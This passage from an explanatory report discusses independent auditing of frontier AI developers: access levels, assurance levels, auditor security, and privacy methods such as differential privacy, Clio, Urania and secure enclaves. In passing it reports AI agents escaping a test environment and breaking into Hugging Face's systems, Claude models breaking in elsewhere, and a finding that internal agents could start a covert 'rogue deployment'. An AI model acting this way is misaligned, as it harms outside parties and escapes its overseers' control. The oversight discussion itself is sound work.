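Auditors rarely choose how much access they get. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators who got access before a model's release had little time. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests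 they already have, but they can hardly design new ones or repeat those that fail.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, such as a list of topics that the developer excluded from the training data. They think it might be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds gray-box access and more detail, for models with a significant jump in capabilities. The highest provides white-box access and comprehensive information, including controlled searches of the training data, and might suit models whose release depends on the result. The proposal is sensible, but someone must judge in advance how much more capable the new model is, and the developer knows most about that.

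METR had deeper access in its pilot assessment of four frontier developers, including non-public information about how they used their own models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Tests of public products alone would have given little basis for a conclusion about those agents.

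Investigators can get much less access after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to understand what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They still produced 91 pages, focusing on how the agents had worked together. But they could not test whether the model would do the same again without access to it. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report for anything outside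 that week.

### People and documents

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, partly supports this view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that documents show how a developer intended a system to work, not how it operates, and that reviewing methods on paper cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

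Interviews can give auditors some of the missing information. At AstraZeneca, an employee told the auditors that the team did not have the training data for one of its systems. Employees can also explain which of two conflicting policies they follow, or which file is worth reading.

Documents alone are often enough to judge whether a company's argument is coherent, so Chiodo overstates the case in saying that a million documents are as useless as none. Staff forget things, protect colleagues and know only their own part of the work, so an auditor needs logs and documents to check what they say in interviews. Auditors should probably talk to staff early, so that they still have time to request records they learn about in those conversations.

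### When a true finding misleads

An auditor with all six kinds of access could still mislead readers by examining the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole, even if the finding itself is true.

In the simplest case, an auditor sees too little because the audit covers only a company's best-behaved product. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, were off for contractors for eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public product in that period might have reported truthfully that its filters worked, and readers could have wrongly inferred that they were on everywhere.

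The audited system may also differ from the one in use. A developer can keep the same model but relax a filter or connect a new tool, which changes what the system can do.

Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help with it as part of software that chains many actions together. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low.

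A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor had tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records are useful because a large amount of unexplained computing may come from a model that nobody told the auditor about. But a small team covering a whole company will examine each part less thoroughly. If a team can do only a narrow audit, it can name the systems it left out so that readers don't assume the findings cover them.

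### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They made the estimates below in January 2026 and describe the costs as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information, key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
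| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; gray-box access, safety documents, computing records, staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
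| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

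The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly, repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. A developer that made five estimates of a risk and published only the lowest would probably pass an AAL-1 audit but might well fail an AAL-2 audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification, and its conclusions should hold even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

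Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR has said it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything. METR's current team at Anthropic appears to have much of the access that AAL-2 calls for. AAL-3 would also require authority to examine any system or decision, and Brundage and colleagues doubted that it was feasible when they wrote.

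If the cost estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic's planned investment in outside evaluation would pay for many such audits, so money is not the main obstacle. Qualified auditors are harder to find, and developers may be reluctant to share what the higher levels require.

A single scale is easy to communicate, but it combines time, access and scope, which do not always need to increase together. In the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues, for example, more queries helped more than deeper access to the system's internals. Readers should therefore ask whether the auditor had the right evidence for a particular claim, as well as which level the audit reached.

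### What developers want to protect

Some of what auditors ask for is valuable to competitors. Gray-box access can reveal a model's size and design, and records of how a company trains its models would help others copy them. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The weights are the most sensitive, since anyone who has them can run the model. Even black-box access has risks, because people have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

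The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Companies would protect training data and weights, and assessors would have to show they can handle privileged access before getting it. The Forum accepts that someone repeating a company's tests may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, while someone bringing their own tests may need only a representative version and existing documents. It regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work, useful "in appropriate contexts".

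Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy. Auditors could send their analyses to run on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing, and cryptographic tools may eventually reduce the need for trust. Casper and colleagues also suspect that employees may pose a greater risk of spreading know-how than auditors do, because developers regularly try to hire each other's staff.

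Most of these safeguards come from other industries, and none fully solves the problem. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a remote service flexible enough for a rigorous audit that also reliably prevents someone from reconstructing the weights. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse to hand over a copy of its weights, but much less reason to refuse supervised analysis on its own premises.

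The Forum's "minimum" is a reasonable principle, but it is hard to settle who decides what is necessary. An auditor cannot ask for a failed test without knowing it exists, and the developer may not volunteer it. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly. If a company still refuses without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. This gives the company a reason to be open while letting it protect real secrets.

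### The auditor's own security

METR's two security incidents are the strongest recent evidence for caution. METR (2026) sorts company data into four tiers, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates. In March 2026 a researcher with no access to the two most sensitive tiers was running an app on a personal cloud server. A flaw exposed it to the internet, and an attacker stole a key and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because the developer had provided the credits free, so there was no bill or natural limit on spending. But the key worked only for public models, so separating the tiers limited the damage.

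The May incident was less costly but more worrying. While attackers were probing METR's public systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models, a bug in one of those systems made unpublished evaluation data accessible in principle. The database should have contained only less sensitive material, but it also held some data from the more sensitive tiers. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

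An outside tester's mistakes can also harm people who have nothing to do with the audit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces the three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic found in July to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. Auditors often need to test models this way to learn how much damage they could do if their safeguards failed, so deeper access can make auditors' mistakes more dangerous.

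These incidents justify the Forum's demand that assessors prove their security first, but they are a poor reason to refuse access altogether. Developers have also had security failures, including OpenAI's escaped agents, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. An evaluator that cannot afford the necessary security could work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The most sensitive data would then stay with the company, but the company would also control the auditor's workplace.

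## Publishing data about users without exposing them

An auditor who works on a company's premises can study sensitive records without taking them away, but others can check the findings only if some of the data behind them becomes public. To check OpenAI's count of users in crisis, for example, outsiders would need figures drawn from some of the most private conversations people have. Deleting names, the obvious precaution, protects people much less than it seems to.

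### Why deleting names is not enough

Netflix once released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber could easily find that person's record. They used the Internet Movie Database, where people discuss films publicly, to identify the Netflix records of known users, and those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

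A few ordinary facts can identify someone because the combination is often unique. Suppose a service publishes the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, and three obscure films were each rated by 1% of them, independently. On average, 0.5 subscribers would have rated all three, so anyone who did is probably the only one. If that person mentions the three films online, they have probably given away the rest of their published record.

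Chat logs are harder to anonymise than tables because identifying details can appear anywhere in them. A hospital that publishes a table can delete the postcode column and round the ages, but a chat user may mention an employer in one message, a child's school in another and an illness in a third. Deleting everything that might identify the user could also delete what the auditor wanted to study.

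Language models have made the problem worse because they can automate re-identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that re-identified users of the forum Hacker News and people interviewed by Anthropic's interviewing tool. Using only pseudonymous profiles and conversations, the agent did work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Unlike the Netflix method, which needed structured data, it works on ordinary text.

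### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

*M* is the procedure that turns data into a published result, with some randomness added. The datasets *x* and *x*′ are identical except that one has an extra record, and the inequality must hold whichever dataset has it. *E* is any set of possible results, and Pr means probability. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and exp(ε) is 2.718 raised to the power ε. A smaller ε makes the two probabilities more alike, so the result reveals less about whether the extra record was there. The last term, δ (delta), is a small amount by which the first probability may exceed the limit set by ε.

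Suppose a chatbot company wants to publish how many of its users discussed suicide last month, and each user can add at most one to the count. It chooses an ε of 0.5 and a δ of zero. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the published number can change the odds that a particular person is in the count by at most that factor. If a colleague thought there was a 10% chance that you were one of these users, the number could raise that to about 15% at most.

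The company can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most one user can add to the count, divided by ε, which here is 1/0.5, or 2. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of two, or about 2.8. The noise is between −6 and +6 95% of the time.

If the true count is 12,000, the published figure will usually be between 11,994 and 12,006, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if six of those users wrote in Icelandic and the company publishes a separate count for them, the same noise will usually put that figure between 0 and 12. If the true number doubled to 12 the next month, nobody could reliably tell from the published figures.

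Each further count about the same people weakens their privacy guarantee. If the company publishes 20 counts, each with an ε of 0.5, their combined ε is 10. The odds could then change by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee offers very little protection. For example, if all 20 counts answer the same question with fresh noise, averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.6. To keep the total ε at 0.5, the company would have to give each count an ε of 0.025, which would raise the standard deviation to 57. That is only 0.5% of 12,000, but more than nine times the size of the Icelandic group.

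Privacy losses from counts of separate groups, such as age brackets, do not add up in this way, because each person is in only one group. But the guarantee also depends on what the company treats as a record. If it treats each conversation as a record and adds only enough noise to hide one, the guarantee for a user with 20 conversations again weakens to 10.

### Facebook's data for Social Science One

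The best-known attempt to use differential privacy for outside scrutiny began in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook agreed to give academics data on how people shared web links. Social Science One, an organisation set up by Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, would choose the researchers without the company's involvement.

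King and Persily expected it to take two months to make the Facebook URLs dataset available to academic researchers, but it took twenty. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, they write that they thought it would be enough to publish totals for each link, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses. Facebook read privacy law more strictly and would not go ahead on those terms. They settled on differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem".

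The dataset that Facebook released in February 2020 covered 38 million links. According to Nayak (2020), in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research*, it included how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to each link, broken down by age, gender, country and month. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, explain that Facebook added Gaussian noise to the counts of what users did but left facts about the links, such as fact-checkers' verdicts, exact. A link qualified only if users had shared it publicly about 100 times, and Facebook added noise to that threshold too.

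Researchers could analyse the table as often as they liked without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise was already in it. However, Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* explains that the company could not meet every request for new statistics from the original data, because differential privacy limits the number of queries. The FAQ also says that the guarantee applies to single actions, such as one click, and gives only "a degree" of protection to a user's actions taken together. Someone who shared hundreds of links was therefore less well protected than someone who shared one.

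Researchers could still learn a lot about popular sites. Bailey and colleagues estimated, with 95% confidence, that US users had viewed links to Fox News between 22.2 and 22.3 billion times over three years. For livebr0adcast.com, a small site with many links that fact-checkers had rated false, they estimated that those links had been viewed between 0.6 and 2 million times. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) also found the noise low enough to estimate reliably how popular news sources were. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) traced four years of news reading in the US using only the most-viewed 1% of sites, partly because smaller ones had too little signal left. These sites accounted for over 77% of views, but a study limited to them cannot show what happened on small, extreme ones.

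Researchers who ignore the noise can also draw wrong conclusions. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its apparent direction. In a simple regression, for example, noise in the explanatory variable would halve the estimated effect if its variance equalled that of the true values. Because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, Evans and King could develop methods that correct for it, though with wider margins of error.

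### The missing half of US users

In September 2021, researchers learned of a much bigger problem, unrelated to the noise. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the discrepancy by comparing the data with a report on top posts that Facebook had just published. Facebook blamed a technical error.

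The mistake made Facebook look worse in at least one study. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%, because the missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the rest. The main conclusion survived, but nobody could have known that in advance. Bailey and colleagues had to attach a note to their paper saying that it described only half the users they had meant to study.

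Even 7% was far too high for Facebook as a whole, where data from the audience-measurement company Nielsen put the share at 2.5%. Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to the 100-share threshold, because people were more likely to publicly share fake news than other links they had seen. The threshold was partly a privacy measure, so privacy protection did distort this estimate, through the selection of links rather than the noise.

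A privacy guarantee limits what the published figures reveal about the people in the original data, but it does not show that the data are complete. It would hold even if the company had left out half the data or invented all of it. Facebook had asked a committee of experts to check its differential privacy, specifically the noise it added to the data. The error discovered later was in the data before the noise was added, and nothing about it suggests that the committee made a mistake.

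Researchers had few ways to find the error. They could use the data only on Facebook's servers, and Fraxanet and colleagues note that the dataset did not include the number of unique users. Publishing that number would have been an easy precaution. With an ε of 0.5, a count of US users in the data would have been accurate to within a few people, and anyone could have seen that it was only half of what it should have been. The count would not prove that the rest of the data were right, but it would reveal large omissions. To find smaller ones, someone independent would need to compare the published table with the company's original records.

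### Summaries of conversations

Differential privacy suits tables of counts, but an auditor who wants to know what people ask a chatbot for may not know in advance what to count. Anthropic's answer was Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private information.
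2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

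Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. For example, one user's question about a graphics card running out of capacity ended up under "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so this kind of analysis is affordable.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. On a similar set about dangerous or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84%, though the researchers attribute part of the drop to poorer test conversations. The 84% figure matters more to an auditor, who is usually looking for harm. When staff checked clusters of real conversations by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

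In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information, and 1.5% still did after the first summary. None of the final cluster descriptions did. This is encouraging, but a language model did the grading, and there were far fewer clusters than conversations. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations each, there were only about 50, and finding no leaks among 50 is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

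Clio's privacy protection depends on models following an instruction to leave out private details, so it is not mathematically guaranteed. Nobody can calculate how often the models will fail, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. Liu and colleagues add that a prompt that works on today's model may not work on the next. Clio's designers acknowledged that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich text descriptions, and relied on several imperfect layers of protection instead.

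### Outside researchers and Clio's successor

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them descriptions and totals but no conversations. They could publish unflattering results, and Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic removed or altered less than 5% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why.

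Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Although this exposed no user, Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows, using a local copy of Clio, that a targeted person's medical details can leak despite the system's layered protections, and disputes that the Imperial audit rules this out.

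The pilot also showed that keeping conversations private can make the results less accurate. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read them. Anthropic had to discard the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore warns against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. An ethics-based auditor would most want to measure users' emotions and Claude's behaviour, but Anthropic points out that the published accuracy figures came from sorting conversations by topic and do not apply to judgements about either.

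A remedy would be to let an independent reviewer read a random sample of the conversations, with the users' consent, answer the same questions as the model, and compare the results. That would give an error rate for each question without opening the whole archive.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Google's Urania, built by Liu and colleagues, tries to combine summaries with differential privacy. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania counts the keywords, again adding noise. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so it cannot repeat a user's words.

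Protecting privacy this way reduces coverage. Liu and colleagues measured how well Urania's summaries matched the topics found by a simplified version of Clio. In the table, ε is the total for all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

Even an ε of 5 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 150, and an ε of 17 allows a factor of 24 million. So the version that keeps most topics has a very weak formal guarantee. The formula describes the worst case, and real leaks may be much rarer, but a company that uses tests to show this is relying on the same kind of evidence that supports Clio. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people who use the chatbot often.

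A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's remaining summaries to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, though it gave both very low marks. The bigger problem for an auditor is that Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared.

Google has started to use these methods on its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for its image generator, and claims that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. By definition, the guarantee only limits what the results reveal, and how strict the limit is depends on ε. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that also processes the data inside secure hardware, so the company sees only the noisy totals.

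### Where privacy and scrutiny conflict

Privacy and scrutiny hardly conflict when the question is about large numbers of people. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 would barely change OpenAI's count of more than a million possibly suicidal users a week. Errors in the company's detector affect that count far more. A company has a weak case if it cites user privacy to avoid publishing such totals or letting an outsider check the detector under supervision.

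Protecting privacy conflicts with publishing accurate figures when groups are small. The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.73 came from only 60 selected men and 33 selected women. If the vendor published those two counts with an ε of 0.5, the noise would raise the ratio to 0.80 or higher about 15% of the time, and the tool would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The published figure for a group of ten disabled applicants would be almost useless.

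Small groups can also have the most to lose. A chatbot may handle a crisis well in English and badly in Icelandic because its developer had fewer Icelandic conversations to train and test it on. Noise would hide this from the public, and a minimum cluster size might remove the Icelandic conversations altogether or merge them with others. King and Persily accepted that obscuring small groups might make some valid research questions impossible to answer. Differential privacy must hide even a serious harm if it happened to only one person, because it exists to hide whether any one person is in the data.

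The company could give the Icelandic count an ε of 2, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7, but people in such small groups are the easiest to identify, and they would then have the weakest protection.

Publishing less often is sometimes better. If the company published a single count for the whole year, with each user still adding at most one, six new users a month would become 72, and noise of 2.8 would be an error of 4%. However, a dangerous fault could then go unreported for a year.

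An auditor with secure access, or a researcher vetted by a regulator, can examine exact counts and individual cases instead of relying on the published figures, and then publish only a conclusion, such as that the chatbot mishandles crises in Icelandic. This protects users while making the problem public, but readers have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters most where the public data are weakest.

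Some checks need no user data. An auditor can write realistic conversations in Icelandic and see how the chatbot responds, much as researchers have sent fictitious résumés to employers. This can show that a fault exists, though not how many people it has harmed, and the developer can fix it without anyone reading a real user's messages.

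## Auditing data and models without holding them

Auditors need real records to count the people a fault has affected. They usually get these records by receiving a copy or working on the company's premises. Four other methods let auditors get answers from data or a model without seeing either.

| Method | How it works | Who must be trusted | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query | The data holder runs the auditor's code and returns the result | The data holder | The question, to the data holder; the result, to the auditor |
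| Secure enclave | Both sides send their secrets to sealed hardware | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software | Whatever the agreed code outputs, and more if the hardware has a flaw |
| Split computation | Several parties each compute on meaningless fragments | At least one of the parties, not to collude with the rest | The result, and whatever people can deduce from it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company computes the answer and proves that it did so correctly | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | The result, and in some systems the model's design |

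### A question about minors, by remote query

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video platform recommends videos that promote self-harm more often to minors than to adults. The platform will not hand over its log of what people were watching. In a remote query, the auditor's code goes to the data and only the result comes back. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how this works with PySyft, free software from a nonprofit of the same name. The question about minors would go through six steps:

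1. The platform loads its log onto a server that it controls. Each row gives a recommendation, the user's age group, and whether the platform's classifier flagged the video as promoting self-harm.
2. The platform gives the auditor mock data, which are invented rows with the same columns.
3. The auditor writes code and tests it on the mock rows. It picks one recommendation per user at random, then counts flagged and unflagged videos for minors and for adults.
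4. The platform's staff read the code to make sure that it doesn't copy out individual records.
5. If they approve it, the server runs the code on the real log and adds noise for differential privacy, within a total privacy budget that the platform has set.
6. The auditor receives four noisy counts.

Suppose the code picks a flagged video for 1,800 of 200,000 minors (0.9%) and for 12,000 of 2 million adults (0.6%). The rate for minors is then 1.5 times the rate for adults. With an ε of 0.5, the noise added for privacy would usually change this ratio by less than 0.01. The random choice of recommendations adds more uncertainty, giving the ratio a 95% confidence interval of about 1.43 to 1.58.

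The auditor has to trust the platform for nearly everything else, because the platform supplies the log, runs the server and learns the question before deciding whether to answer. The case study criticises ready-made data interfaces because they let a company define which audits are possible, but a company has much the same power if it must approve every piece of code.

Mock data can also hide problems. If the platform stores unknown ages as zero, the code will count those users as minors, and mock data without those zeros won't reveal the error. The auditor could find it by first asking for the number of users at each age, but this would use up some of the privacy budget.

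### The trials at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

OpenMined tried this method with the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The first project of the Call's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes ended in November 2023. For this project, OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and four outside researchers sent queries to both platforms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter.

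According to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise, LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. The first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms, and the others built on them. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of them. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job advertisements across industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms handled suggestive content. Since they never saw the underlying data, they avoided the legal liability that usually comes with seeing it.

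These findings come from live commercial systems, but none of the analyses OpenMined highlights is about the extremist content the Call was set up to fight. The case study goes too far in concluding that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems", because the two platforms volunteered and set the privacy budgets themselves. According to the same case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

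### Secure enclaves

A remote query doesn't protect the auditor's own secrets, such as test prompts. If a developer sees the prompts, they can end up in the model's training data, deliberately or by accident, which will make its next score too high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer into which both sides can put their secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists three guarantees. The hardware keeps the enclave's memory inaccessible even to the operating system, it disables debugging tools, and it can produce a signed statement of what code is running, known as an attestation. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other can rely on that statement:

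1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints.
4. Both parties check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprints against those of the software they agreed on.
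5. If everything matches, one party sends its encrypted model and the other its encrypted prompts.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software produced it. The enclave's software therefore has to come from public source code that always compiles to identical files, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the fingerprints. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users can't check it this way and have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the guarantees would require the manufacturer and the cloud company to collude.

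That holds only if the hardware and software have no exploitable flaws, and researchers have repeatedly found some. In a side-channel attack, for instance, an outsider infers secrets from traces such as timing. *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, reports tests of enclaves on cloud machines. The basic guarantees worked, but some firmware had a fingerprint and no public source code to compare it with. Checking is also slow and takes specialist skill, so most auditors will have to rely on a specialist's word. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a system of this general kind, including 15 on the public summary.

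### What enclave audits have cost

In the procedure proposed in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave runs the auditor's tests and publishes a signed record that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. When people later use the model in another enclave, they receive evidence that it is the model that was audited. This would guard against a developer having one model audited and selling another.

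The researchers, all at Cambridge, built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
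| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues reported that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but by their own prices it cost 48 times as much. The lower figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, and the loss of accuracy came mainly from compressing the model to fit.

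Newer hardware has removed most of that overhead. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip can run an enclave with less than 5% overhead. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of the chip by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Creating, approving and running one evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. They agreed quickly partly because nothing was at stake. The model was GPT-2, which had been public for years, and the test data were five rows of a biology dataset.

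In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which two outside organisations tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Each side could also hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out.

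Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the method to keeping exam questions from a student. In the trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave. With no independent cloud company involved, the evaluators relied on the chip makers and the software checks for protection against Google. The trial used one of Google's smaller models on a single H100 chip. The largest models need many chips, and the report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model.

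### Splitting a computation between parties

In secure multi-party computation, several computers each work on fragments of the data that mean nothing on their own. Suppose three video platforms are willing to reveal their combined count of minors who saw flagged videos, but not their individual counts. They use three servers run by different organisations and keep only the last four digits of every sum.

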